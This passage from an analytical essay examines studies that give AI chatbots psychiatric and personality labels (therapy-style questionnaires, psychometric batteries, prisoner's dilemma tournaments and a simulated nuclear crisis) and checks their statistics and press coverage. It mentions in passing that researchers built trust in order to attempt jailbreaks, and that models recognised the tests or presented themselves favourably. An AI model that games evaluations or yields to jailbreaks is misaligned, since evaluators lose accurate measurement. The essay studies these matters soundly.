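Psychiatrists also use questionnaires, which give scores labels such as "severe anxiety" that fit easily into a headline. Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025) reported in *When AI Takes the Couch* that ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini all scored above clinical thresholds when a researcher treated them as therapy patients. The University of Luxembourg team posted the first version in December 2025 and a much larger revision in July 2026. The revision confirms that the models return to the same few themes when they talk about themselves. It also shows that their anxiety scores fall almost to zero when the interviewer stops acting as a therapist.

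### Casting the model as a client

Khadangi and colleagues first assigned each model the role of client and took the role of therapist themselves. They asked questions from a list that a clinic publishes for therapists, about early years, relationships, self-criticism, work and the future. Between answers they offered reassurance, such as "You can fully trust me as your therapist". They wanted to build trust partly so that they could later attempt jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. They never told a model that its training had been traumatic. The sessions with each model went on for up to four weeks.

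The model then filled in more than 20 questionnaires, still in the role of client. Besides the Big Five, these covered anxiety, depression, autism, ADHD, obsessive-compulsive disorder, dissociation (feeling detached from oneself or one's surroundings) and shame about trauma. Some suit a chatbot particularly badly. The Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale is for new mothers, the Geriatric Depression Scale is for old people, and the Vanderbilt ADHD scale is for parents rating a child. The researchers adapted the wording slightly, changing "over the past week" to "over your recent interactions with users".

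They also asked the model to answer "as honestly as you can about your own typical experience". A therapy client usually has fears and regrets, and a chatbot may have none. If so, it can't both answer honestly and stay in character as a client, and a high score may only mean that it stayed in character.

The team tested three modes of ChatGPT, two of Grok and two of Gemini. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, declined the role of patient. It turned the conversation to the researchers' wellbeing and would not answer the questionnaires as if they described an inner life. Khadangi and colleagues call this a negative control because it shows that therapy questions do not produce accounts of distress in every model. Claude's refusal does not show how anxious it would have appeared if it had answered.

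### What a clinical cut-off means

The most important scale in this study is the GAD-7, a screening questionnaire for generalised anxiety disorder. It lists seven problems, such as "Trouble relaxing", and asks how often each has bothered the respondent over the last two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). Totals range from 0 to 21, with conventional thresholds of 5 for mild anxiety, 10 for moderate and 15 for severe. Higher numbers indicate more anxiety on all seven items, so a tendency to choose high numbers regardless of the question would look like anxiety.

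Researchers set a cut-off by comparing people's scores with diagnoses that clinicians make independently. They look for a score with high sensitivity $s$, the share of people with the disorder who reach it, and high specificity $t$, the share of people without the disorder who stay below it. If a proportion $\pi$ of the people tested have the disorder, the probability that somebody at or above the cut-off has it is

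$$P(\text{disorder} \mid \text{score} \geq \text{cut-off}) = \frac{s\pi}{s\pi + (1-t)(1-\pi)}$$

If a test has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, and 10% of the people who take it have the disorder, then the probability that someone who scores above the cut-off has it is $0.09/(0.09 + 0.18)$, or one in three. Even for people, such a score justifies a proper interview but not a diagnosis.

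Nobody can estimate any of the three numbers for a chatbot, because no clinician can diagnose it independently of what it writes. "Above the threshold for severe anxiety" therefore means only that its answers add up to a total that would be worrying in a person. Khadangi and colleagues accept this, and describe the use of human cut-offs as "an interpretive metaphor, not a literal diagnosis". However, the first version of their paper gives two cut-offs for severe anxiety, 15 and above in the text and 16 and above in the caption of the score table. Gemini 3.0 Pro's score of 15 in one format counts as severe anxiety under the first cut-off and moderate anxiety under the second.

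### What the first version claimed

According to the abstract, all three models "meet or exceed thresholds for overlapping syndromes", with Gemini showing the most severe profiles. The models' stories about themselves got at least as much attention. Gemini compared its early training on text to "waking up in a room where a billion televisions are on at once". It described the later stage, in which people's ratings steer the model, as an adolescence with "Strict Parents", and called red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, "gaslighting on an industrial scale". Grok wrote about "hitting those invisible walls". ChatGPT was more guarded and talked more about its users than about its training.

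Khadangi and colleagues pointed out that language models' training data includes therapy blogs and trauma memoirs, so the models could be expected to produce a plausible story of a hard childhood. But they argued that the responses "go beyond role-play", mainly because each model kept to the same few themes across dozens of questions. Anyone playing a part well would also be consistent, however, and a model can refer to its earlier answers in a long conversation. Khadangi and colleagues also argued that the themes continued when they changed the mode or the format, and that the three models differed from one another, which generic role play would not explain.

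Their other argument was that the stories matched the questionnaire scores. A model that wrote about fear and shame also ticked the items about fear and shame. But it did both while playing the same role, and the match was incomplete. On the Big Five questionnaire, all three models had "relatively low neuroticism by human standards", although neuroticism is the trait that covers worry and distress. If a person's scores showed severe anxiety, extreme worry and low neuroticism, a psychologist would suspect a problem with at least one of the tests.

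### One model, two formats, two sets of scores

The team gave each questionnaire in two formats, one item per prompt and the whole form in a single prompt. On the worry scale, which runs from 16 to 80, ChatGPT's extended thinking mode scored 80 when given one item at a time and 16 when given the whole form. The table gives the scores on five other scales, with the item-by-item score first.

| Scale (maximum) | ChatGPT, extended thinking | Grok 4 Expert | Gemini 3.0 Pro | Gemini 3.0 Fast |
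|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety, GAD-7 (21) | 12 / 0 | 7 / 0 | 15 / 19 | 7 / 16 |
| Autism (50) | 31 / 13 | 25 / 24 | 38 / 33 | 21 / 30 |
| Dissociation (100) | 23 / 0 | 0 / 32 | 88 / 54 | 12 / 39 |
| Trauma-related shame (72) | 3 / 1 | 47 / 1 | 72 / 66 | 1 / 49 |
| Mystical experience (150) | 72 / 0 | 150 / 0 | 150 / 123 | 92 / 124 |

Khadangi and colleagues explain the low whole-form scores by saying that ChatGPT and Grok often recognised the test when they saw all of it, named it, and then gave the healthiest answers. This fits most of the ChatGPT and Grok scores, but not Grok's dissociation score, which rose from 0 to 32, just past the cut-off of 30. It also does not fit Gemini 3.0 Fast, which scored higher on all five scales when given the whole form.

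The two versions of Gemini also differed more from each other than the brands did. When given one item at a time, Gemini 3.0 Pro scored the maximum of 72 for trauma-related shame, while Gemini 3.0 Fast scored 1, less than ChatGPT. The claim that Gemini has the worst symptoms therefore applies mostly to one version. Grok 4 Fast Beta had the highest autism score in the study, 40, when given the whole form.

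The first version describes ChatGPT's scores on the GAD-7 as "rarely zero", but four of the six scores in its table are zero. The table also gives only one score for each combination of mode and format, so a reader cannot tell how much the scores would change if the researchers repeated the same test. The models may still have a stable way of describing themselves in words, but these problems rule out quoting a single number, such as 12 for ChatGPT, as the product's anxiety level.

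### From preprint to "off the charts"

The Decoder's headline, *AI models score off the charts on psychiatric tests*, is the most dramatic, but it continues "when researchers treat them as therapy patients", and the article is good. It covers the effect of the format, Claude's refusal and the fact that the researchers do not claim the models are conscious. It also compares Gemini's description of itself with how language models behave, which the study does not do. Gemini told its therapist that it would "rather be useless than be wrong", but The Decoder notes that language models often struggle to admit when they don't know something, which is a good reason to doubt the self-description.

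The Week titled its article *Can AI feel distress?* (2026), a question the experiment could not answer either way. The article counts Claude among four models treated as clients but omits that Claude refused. It quotes John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who studies AI in mental health, as saying that chatbots "have biases that can shift depending on use and over time", whether or not the outputs are intrinsic to the models. His January 2026 comment describes the later revision better than the version he was commenting on.

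Other outlets changed the claim more. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, wrote in its headline that chatbots "recall" trauma, although its article explains that the answers do not prove that machines feel emotions. A model does not remember its training the way a person remembers childhood. It can write about the process because people have published a great deal about how such models are made. HMP Global, which organises medical conferences, presented the study as "a provocative new analysis published in Nature", but *Nature* had only reported on the preprint in its news pages.

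Improve the News, a site that presents opposing readings of a story side by side, mentioned signs of PTSD in its headline. None of the questionnaires in the study screens for PTSD. The closest is the inventory of trauma-related shame, on which ChatGPT never scored more than 3 out of 72. The site also included a sceptical reading, which held that the study overstates the "self-narratives".

Salis wrote in AIGazine, the site that had called Grok the most extroverted system, that Grok "came out on top" and that several other models "struggled to maintain emotional balance". The first version of the study does describe Grok as "psychologically stable" overall, but this summarizes its answers in the role of a client. The researchers gave the models no task at which they could do well or badly. If anything in the protocol resembled a test of good conduct, it was whether a model would accept the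 role, and only Claude declined.

The longest headline is among the more careful. In *Researchers put ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok on the therapist's couch*, Dolan (2026) wrote for PsyPost that the AIs "described" their training as a chaotic childhood. A second headline on the same article begins "When treated as therapy clients" and uses the phrase "generate elaborate narratives" for what chatbots do. "Described" and "generate" are both accurate, and the second headline opens with the condition under which the result holds.

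### The same questions from four kinds of interviewer

For the revision, Khadangi and colleagues ran four new experiments totalling 525 sessions, which produced 7,600 coded records. They used five products: ChatGPT Instant, ChatGPT Thinking, Grok Expert, Grok Fast and Gemini Flash. Each experimental condition had 25 sessions, five with each product, and the researchers switched off memory and personalisation so that nothing carried over between sessions. These repetitions are the main improvement on the first version. The researchers did not include Claude. They also left out Gemini's Pro model, which had produced the most extreme scores in December, so the revision does not test whether those scores would recur.

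One experiment kept the questions the same and changed the interviewer's manner. The interviewer was a warm, supportive therapist in 25 sessions, and in another 25 used a form of cognitive therapy in which the client has to restate each answer in a more balanced way. The remaining sessions used either a neutral structured interview or a "boundary" style, which invited the model to say if presenting itself as having feelings would be misleading. Every session ended with the GAD-7, given one item at a time.

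| Interviewer | Mean GAD-7 score | Sessions in the moderate or severe range | Sessions in the severe range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm therapist | 13.1 | 80% | 32% |
| Cognitive therapist | 14.0 | 96% | 40% |
| Neutral interviewer | 0.04 | 0% | 0% |
| Boundary style | 0.00 | 0% | 0% |

A mean of 0.04 over 25 sessions amounts to a single point in one session. The boundary figures exclude one session in which the model declined to answer any items. The warm and boundary styles differ by more than four standard deviations, which is extremely large by the norms of psychology.

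At the end of each of the 100 sessions, the interviewer asked whether the model had recognised the test, and every time the model named it correctly. This weakens the December explanation that ChatGPT and Grok gave healthy answers because they had recognised the questionnaire. Models that could name the GAD-7 still scored 13 or 14 on it with a sympathetic therapist. Recognition may play some part when a model sees the whole form at once, but it isn't enough to lower the score.

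The four styles differ in more than warmth, so the cause of the gap is hard to identify. The warm prompt cast the model as a client, while the neutral prompt cast it as a respondent and told it to avoid emotional reassurance language. The cognitive prompt said the therapist would ask for a "less catastrophic" view, which implies that the first answer will be catastrophic. The boundary prompt ruled out clinical diagnostic language for any model that thought a display of feelings would mislead, so a score of zero under that prompt is close to what the instructions asked for.

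To separate the effect of the role from the effect of warmth, the team would have to give the GAD-7 to a client with a cold therapist and to an interviewee with a kind interviewer. They used this design in another experiment, with 200 sessions, but asked only open questions. The word "client" could therefore still account for most of the effect.

Zero may also be the most accurate answer. The script asks how often problems have bothered the model "over the last 2 weeks", and a model that starts a new conversation without memory has no previous two weeks to report on. On that reading, the model answered the neutral interviewer literally but was performing for the therapist. Khadangi and colleagues do not go that far, but they do state that the human ranges "carry no diagnostic meaning for the models".

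### Themes that came back in new conversations

The other experiments tested whether the *themes* of the stories depend on the therapy setting as much as the scores do. The researchers looked for 11 motifs in each answer, including training, punishment or shame, fear of replacement, pressure from evaluation, and limits or constraints. Whoever coded an answer did not know which condition it came from. If $x_{rm}$ is 1 when answer $r$ contains motif $m$ and 0 when it does not, the index for a session is

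$$\text{ATMI} = \sum_r \sum_{m=1}^{11} x_{rm}$$

In half of the 200 sessions on conversational history, the researchers put every question in a new conversation so that the model could not see its earlier answers. The index kept 96.4% of its value. The first answers contained the same number of motifs with and without the history, but the number then rose during continuous conversations and fell slightly across separate ones. These results counter the objection that a model stays consistent only because it can read its earlier replies.

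In another experiment, the interviewer interrupted after five questions with a "corrected summary", which stated that the client felt no shame and did not regard constraints as punishment. The motifs continued at about the same rate. Khadangi and colleagues acknowledge that their correction mentioned shame, punishment and replacement, and so may have prompted the model to bring them up again. Telling the model not to treat its earlier self-descriptions as memories had no clear effect overall, but sharply reduced Gemini's motifs.

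The team then restricted how the models could express themselves. When they banned words such as "training" and "developers", explicit mentions of training fell from 17.1% of answers to 1.1%, while shame stayed at a little over 40%. When they instead told the models to write about themselves in the third person and in unemotional language, shame disappeared from all 175 answers, explicit mentions of training rose to 60%, and limits or constraints came up in 99%. The motifs also appeared in a performance review without a therapist, where Grok produced many more of them.

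Khadangi and colleagues infer from these results a "stable alignment conflict schema", a fixed set of themes that recur when the models describe themselves. They also considered two other explanations, a role-play script and a story that builds up within the conversation, but find the schema consistent with more of their main observations (nine of ten) than either alternative.

The results show that the themes are stable, but whether they amount to a conflict depends on what the index counts. A sentence such as "the model cannot verify recent events" would add a point for limits or constraints, just as a confession of shame adds a point for shame. Under the third-person instruction, shame fell from 42.3% of answers to none, but the overall index barely changed because technical statements replaced emotional ones. The index therefore does not measure distress. Its stability may reflect little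 more than chatbots' tendency to talk about their training and limits when asked about themselves, since they have few other true things to say about their past.

The questions also supply some of the themes. The question that drew the most motifs, about 4.5 per answer, was "How do you relate to the people who evaluate or rely on you?" Two of the motifs are pressure from evaluation and a sense of worth that depends on being useful. Others are about a recurring fear, a failure and an "inner critic". All the prompts addressed the model by its product name. The revision suggests giving a model a different identity as a future control. If a chatbot playing a retired postman still talks about evaluation and replacement, the themes belong to the model in a stronger sense than anyone has shown so far.

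### How the wording changed between versions

| Subject | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the stories are | Answers that "go beyond role-play" and show internalised self-models of distress | "a reproducible conditional organisation of model output" |
| Effect of the setting | It changes the severity of symptoms but "does not erase the underlying narrative" | The interviewer's manner decides whether training comes out as confession or as technical description |
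| Differences between models | "qualitatively different" personalities and psychopathologies | One set of themes "spoken with three accents" |
| Inner experience | No claim, but the behaviour is "like a mind with synthetic trauma" | Outside the scope of the design |

Most of these changes narrow the claims. The team keeps the term "synthetic psychopathology" but now calls it an "operational label". One claim is stronger than before, because the team now presents a "stable schema", which suggests something fixed in the model, as the best explanation of the data. The most important addition, which is missing from the December 2025 abstract, is that the symptoms appear or disappear depending on the interviewer.

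The recurring themes survived, and with better evidence than before. So did some differences between the model families. In therapy settings, Gemini produced more shame, Grok more vigilance and pressure from evaluation, and ChatGPT more guarded remarks about its constraints. To compare the profiles, the team used cosine similarity, which for two lists of motif rates $a$ and $b$ is

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_m a_m b_m}{\sqrt{\sum_m a_m^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_m b_m^2}}$$

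The similarity score equals 1 when the rates in the two profiles are proportional. In the revision, the three families scored between 0.947 and 0.971 against one another. These scores leave room for real differences in emphasis, because rates cannot be negative and this pushes the measure upwards. Suppose two models both mention constraints in 90% of their answers. One mentions shame in 60% and vigilance in 30%, and the other mentions shame in 30% and vigilance in 60%. Their similarity is $1.17/1.26$, or 0.93, even though one mentions shame twice as often as the other.

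The larger study's results do not reproduce the ranking by severity that many readers took from the first version. With a warm or a cognitive therapist, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini had "broadly similar" profiles on the GAD-7 and scored highest on the items about worry and difficulty relaxing. The study gives no support for a headline calling one of the three more anxious than the others, at least for the versions tested.

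For people who use chatbots for support, the interviewer's effect on the model matters more than any ranking. A lonely user is likely to write warmly and at length, and the experiment suggests that a model may respond by talking about its own shame and fear. A developer who checked the same model with neutral questions would see almost none of this. Khadangi and colleagues therefore recommend testing such products in long, warm conversations. The study warns that users may grow attached to a "fellow sufferer" or find their own dark thoughts confirmed, but it had no human participants, so these warnings are still hypotheses.

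### "Agressive Narcissist with Depression"

Researchers also use clinical labels in their own titles. In *Is your LLM an Agressive* [sic] *Narcissist with Depression?*, Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026) gave 11 questionnaires in Russian to 22 models and collected 9,642 records. Five of the questionnaires screen for anxiety, depression and other psychiatric symptoms, and the others cover personality, hostility, attachment and the "dark triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. They gave each model the whole questionnaire in a single prompt, three times at each of several temperatures. They had first tested several prompts and chosen the one that produced the fewest refusals, which is practical but makes a response like Claude's in the Luxembourg study less likely.

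The answer to the question in the title is mostly no. Nearly all the models scored high on neuroticism, but they showed symptoms of anxiety more often than of depression. The dominant attachment style was secure for 17 of the 21 models that completed the attachment questionnaire. Qwen3 scored highest on aggression and Machiavellianism. GigaChat, a Russian model from Sber, fits the title most closely, with the highest depression scores and pronounced dark traits. One of OpenAI's models showed no depressive symptoms.

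The depression scores are also among the weakest evidence in the paper, because the depression scales correlate poorly with one another. Their correlations ranged from 0.34 to 0.63, and only one was clearly distinguishable from chance. The anxiety scales correlated better, at 0.44 to 0.76. Symptom scores also varied more from run to run than personality scores did. Fedorinina and colleagues compare this with people, whose symptoms come and go while their traits last.

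There is a simpler explanation for at least part of the pattern. The team measured variation with the coefficient of variation, $CV = 100\,s/\bar{x}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of a score over repeated runs and $\bar{x}$ is its mean. When the mean is close to zero, the result can be huge. Suppose that a model scores $a$ in one run out of $n$ and zero in all the others. Then $\bar{x} = a/n$ and $s = a/\sqrt{n}$, so

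$$CV = 100\sqrt{n}$$

however small $a$ is. With five runs this gives 223.6%, exactly the highest value that Fedorinina and colleagues report for DeepSeek-R1. One mild answer among four sets of zeros would be enough to produce it. They advise caution about such values, and note that some of the largest occur on scales with very low means, but they still read them as substantial variability. A model that reports no symptoms in most runs can look less stable on this measure than one that always reports severe symptoms.

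The Eysenck inventory, one of the personality questionnaires, includes a lie scale to catch people who present themselves too favourably. Eighteen of the 22 models had raised scores on it. A psychologist who saw this in a person would be wary of their other answers. Fedorinina and colleagues instead attribute the scores to training models to be safe and sociable. This is plausible, but the same training could also affect the answers about mood and hostility.

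The limitations section is much more cautious than the title. It states that the psychometric validity of the results "remains uncertain", that the profiles may reflect common patterns in language, and that comparing them with behaviour was beyond the scope of the work. The ethics section adds that terms such as "depression" are "metaphorical and operational" when applied to models. It warns that assigning psychological traits to AI may lead users to mistake it for a conscious being, a risk that the title increases.

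Some of the models' explanations of their answers support the cautious reading. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote that it had no real self to base a preference on and was not allowed to lie, so it always answered 1 as a "universal solution". Fedorinina and colleagues point out that such explanations may not describe how a model arrived at its answers. But a scorer given o4-mini's answers would still add them up and assign a level of depression.

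## "Ruthless" Gemini and "hawkish" Claude: characters inferred from games

Games avoid one weakness of questionnaires and therapy sessions because they record what a model does, not what it writes about itself. But the characters people infer from the moves are still interpretations, as "selfish" was in the Carnegie Mellon study. Two studies by scholars of military strategy in Britain produced some of the best-known of these labels: a "ruthless" Gemini, an OpenAI model too trusting to survive, and a Claude that played the "calculating hawk" with nuclear weapons.

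### A dilemma with an uncertain end

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in seven tournaments of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 point each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 points and the other gets none. As in the Carnegie Mellon sharing game, defecting always earns a player more in a single round, but two defectors earn less than two cooperators.

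Repetition changes the calculation, because a player can punish a defection in the next round. Payne and Alloui-Cros ended each match after any round with a fixed probability $p$, and stopped every match at 30 rounds. Suppose the opponent plays Grim Trigger, a strategy that cooperates until the first defection and then defects for good. If $\delta = 1 - p$ is the chance of another round, and we ignore the 30-round limit, a player who always cooperates earns $3/(1-\delta)$ points on average. A player who always defects earns 5 points in the first round and 1 in each later one. Cooperation therefore pays when

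$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} > 5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p < \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The cooperator can expect 30 points and the defector 14 when $p = 10\%$, compared with 4 and 5.3 when $p = 75\%$. The tournaments used probabilities of 10, 25 and 75%. The prompt gave the models the payoffs, the probability and the match history, and set them the goal of maximising their total score.

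Six of the tournaments began with 24 players: two copies each of a Google model, an OpenAI model and ten traditional strategies such as Grim Trigger. After each phase, a program gave successful strategies more copies. A strategy with $N$ copies and an average score of $F$ per move went into the next phase with roughly

$$N' = N\left(\frac{F}{\bar F}\right)^2$$

copies, where $\bar F$ is the average score across strategies. Weak strategies could therefore disappear within a few phases. Claude 3 Haiku, from Anthropic, joined only the seventh tournament. The researchers ran each tournament once. The table shows how often the models cooperated.

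| Tournament | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-3.5 Turbo, 10% | 63.1% | 80.9% | – |
| The same models, 25% | 47.3% | 80.2% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% | – |
| The same models, 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% | – |
| The same models, 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% | – |
| The same models, 10%, with a random player added in each phase | 84.4% | 87.3% | – |
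| The same models and Claude 3 Haiku, 10% | 92.5% | 95.7% | 95.8% |

Reports of the study give the number of decisions as either 30,000 or 140,000. The decisions by language models in the paper's table add up to 31,949. The larger figure may be a rough count that also includes moves by the traditional strategies, since the tournaments' settings imply about 120,000 moves by all players.

### Where "strict and punitive" came from

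In its headline, the technology site 404 Media called Gemini "strict and punitive" and ChatGPT "catastrophically" cooperative. Both descriptions use the paper's wording, or close to it, but each applies to only a narrow part of the results.

In the last tournament, Gemini cooperated on 92.5% of its moves, its highest rate in any tournament, which a reader would hardly guess from the headline. Payne and Alloui-Cros call its play there strict and punitive, but they mean its behaviour once trust had broken down. After an opponent had exploited it, Gemini cooperated in the next round only 9% of the time, compared with 47% for OpenAI's model and 63% for Anthropic's.

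The catastrophe happened in the tournament with a 75% chance of ending. GPT-4o mini, which kept cooperating while Gemini defected almost every time, had died out by the third of the five phases, after 194 decisions. OpenAI's models survived the other six tournaments. In one of them, GPT-4o mini finished with three copies and Gemini with two. "ChatGPT" in the headline refers to two specific models that the researchers accessed through a programming interface, without the chatbot's system prompt.

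The researchers themselves called Gemini "ruthless", and the word fits its moves in the 75% tournament. But Gemini had instructions to score as many points as possible, and defecting was the better way to do that in such short matches. Its written reasons suggest that it worked this out. In a sample of them from that tournament, Gemini mentioned the likely length of the match 146 times and cooperated in only one of those cases, when it wrongly expected four rounds instead of the true average of 1.33. A player that defects because it has worked out the odds is following its instructions competently, and would presumably cooperate if the odds changed, as Gemini did when the chance of ending was 10%.

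The models had to answer with the letter C or D, so a bias toward one letter could have affected the results. Such a bias can't explain Gemini's shift from mostly C to almost entirely D when only the probability changed. It could have contributed to GPT-4o mini's high rates of C, though that model switched to D most of the time after an opponent exploited it.

Payne and Alloui-Cros also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to sketch the players' characters from the reasons they gave, then pressed it to compare them with figures from international relations. It likened Gemini to Henry Kissinger, OpenAI's model to Woodrow Wilson and Anthropic's to George H. W. Bush. These comparisons are entertaining, but they are one model's impression of what other models wrote.

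### The same characters in 25 models

In April 2026 a much larger study provided a check from outside the original team. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, collecting 826,990 decisions over 51,906 trials. Ten of the games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, measured cooperation. The models knew in advance how many rounds they would play, usually ten. The options were labelled with neutral letters, such as J and F, which changed at random between trials to cancel out any response bias.

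The models behaved much alike in auctions and in games where both players gain by making the same choice. In the cooperation games, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows rates for a selection of models, including how often each cooperated after an opponent cooperated and after an opponent defected.

| Model | Cooperation overall | After cooperation | After defection |
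|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 50.3% | 67.2% | 18.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5% | 54.0% | 11.1% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.4% | 64.8% | 4.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.7% | 62.8% | 0.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8% | 68.5% | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% |

GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash also played in the 2025 tournaments. OpenAI's model is again more cooperative and forgiving, so the earlier comparison holds for those versions, but the cooperation rates are very different. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated on 85% of its moves in the 2025 tournament with a 10% chance of ending, against 28.5% here. The games, the opponents and whether the models knew which round was last all differed. Together, these differences changed Gemini's rate by far more than the gap between the two companies' models.

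The newer versions often reverse the order. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated nine times as often as GPT-5 Mini. Someone who chose an OpenAI model in 2026 because ChatGPT was "catastrophically" cooperative could have picked one of the least cooperative models in the study. The Claude models, previously known as the most forgiving players, forgave a defection between 4 and 9% of the time, less often than GPT-4o mini.

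The Gemini 3 models kept part of Gemini's 2025 character. All three almost never forgave a defection. They were also sensitive to the end of the game. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54% of the time in round nine and never in round ten, when nobody could punish it any more. But this sensitivity isn't unique to Google's models, since GPT-4.1's cooperation rate fell from 47% to 1.5% at the same point.

Affonso concludes that the developer is the main predictor of cooperation. The four larger Claude models fall within a narrow range, from 69.0 to 71.5%, but Google's models range from 8.3 to 56.8% and OpenAI's from 1.5 to 53.7%, so "Google's character" and "OpenAI's character" don't mean much. Affonso also compared the models' written reasoning and found that it was more alike within companies than between them, but this difference disappeared when the Claude models were excluded.

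Comparisons between cheap and expensive models need particular care, because the two groups had different opponents. The nine frontier models met only fixed strategies, with one trial for each combination of game and opponent. The 16 others, mostly cheaper models, also played one another, including such habitual defectors as GPT-5 Nano. If a share $q$ of a model's rounds follows cooperation by the opponent, and the model cooperates at rate $a$ after cooperation and $d$ after defection, its overall rate is roughly

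$$c = qa + (1-q)d$$

For Claude Opus 4.6, $q$ was 0.72, and for Claude Haiku 4.5 it was 0.50. If opponents had cooperated with Haiku as often as they did with Opus, its rate would be about 51% under the formula instead of 37%, which would close nearly half the gap between the two models. This estimate is rough because some opponents copy the model's moves, so a cooperative model gets more cooperation in return. Still, a more cooperative disposition in Opus can't explain the whole gap.

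The paper also contains an error that would make a misleading headline. Affonso warns that a business replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 Mini would get a model that "defects 33 times more frequently". Defection actually less than doubles, from 49.7% to 93.7%, while cooperation falls from 50.3% to 6.3%. The figure of 33 comes from dividing GPT-4o mini's cooperation rate by that of GPT-5 Nano, a smaller model than GPT-5 Mini. The broader point, that an upgrade can change how a model treats its partners, is still well supported.

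### A nuclear crisis as a game

The other set of labels comes from a simulated nuclear crisis. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement.

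The models chose from 30 actions described in words, ranging from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Each action also had a number, from −95 to 1000, that was not shown to the models. The program moved territory towards the side whose action had the higher number, in proportion to the difference. A lead of 5 points won the game outright. If neither side reached that lead, the side with more territory at the end won.

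One of the most alarming results is that no model ever chose any of the eight conciliatory actions, which ranged from a symbolic concession to surrender. But under these rules, a player who conceded anything lost territory unless the opponent conceded even more. The models saw the territory change after each turn, so their reluctance to give ground may have been a sensible response to the game. The program also gave full weight to a threat against cities only after one side had crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes on military targets in a limited area. This gave players who wanted such threats to count a reason to cross the threshold.

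Some of the briefings also pushed the models towards nuclear use. The "first strike" scenario told both sides that success "requires decisive nuclear action". Another told a leader facing the overthrow of the regime that "all options must be considered". The game is a fair test of how models play under these conditions, but not of whether they would think of nuclear weapons unprompted.

### Three figures that reports run together

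According to Payne, tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of the games, and strategic strikes, which would destroy cities, were threatened in 76%. Full strategic war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower step, but the program randomly triggered a simulated accident that raised the model's action to the top of the scale.

A second 95% figure in the paper has caused some confusion. In 95% of the games, both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, which can mean no more than announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration. King's College London used this figure in its headline, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026). The sentence below the headline changes signalling to "threatening nuclear strikes", and further down the researcher is quoted giving 95% as the figure for tactical nuclear use.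 All three statements have some basis in the paper, but the university's headline is weaker than its researcher's claim, so someone who read only the headline would miss the most serious of the three.

The press mostly used the higher figure. Live Science's headline, *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows*, matches the paper's count of tactical use and makes clear that the strikes were simulated. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) also suggests that AI likes such weapons, which nobody measured. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported the 95% and 76% figures separately, though under the heading "Different LLMs, different characters".

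The text of the Axios article also states that all of the models used tactical weapons in nearly all simulations. This confuses games with players. Claude crossed the tactical threshold in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%, an average of about 76%. If each side in a game crosses it with that probability, independently of the other, the chance that at least one does so is

$$1 - (1 - 0.76)^2 = 0.94$$

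Nuclear use can occur in 95% of games even though each model refrains from it in about a quarter of its own. GPT-5.2 refrained in more than a third.

The 95% may be a little high. It counts games in which a side's action had a value of 450 or more, but the actions valued at 850 and 950 are threats, not strikes. Payne mentions three times when a side threatened a strategic strike before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If those threats came in three separate games without a strike, the share with actual use would be 17 out of 21, or 81%. Accidents, which occurred in 86% of games, could also have raised a side's action to 450 or more. Even 81% would justify a worried headline about the simulation.

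Payne (2026) misdescribes a figure from his own paper in *Shall we play a game?*, an article for the university's website. He writes that opponents backed down only 25% of the time after tactical nuclear use, but in the paper 25% is the rate after nuclear actions of every kind, including mere signalling. For tactical use, the paper gives 18% in one place and 14% in another. Either figure strengthens his point, because it means nuclear strikes deterred opponents even less often than he wrote.

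### What 12 games can show

Excluding games in which a model played itself, Claude won eight and lost four, GPT-5.2 won six and lost six, and Gemini won four and lost eight. Axios reported that Claude was the most successful model, with a win rate of 67%. That is correct for this tournament, but it needs a margin of error if used to predict how Claude would do in further games.

A common way to calculate one is the Wilson interval. For an observed win rate $\hat p$ in $n$ games, it runs between

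$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z = 1.96$ for a 95% interval. Over many experiments, about 95% of the intervals calculated in this way will contain the true rate.

| Model | Won–lost | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8–4 | 67% | 39 to 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6–6 | 50% | 25 to 75% |
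| Gemini 3 Flash | 4–8 | 33% | 14 to 61% |

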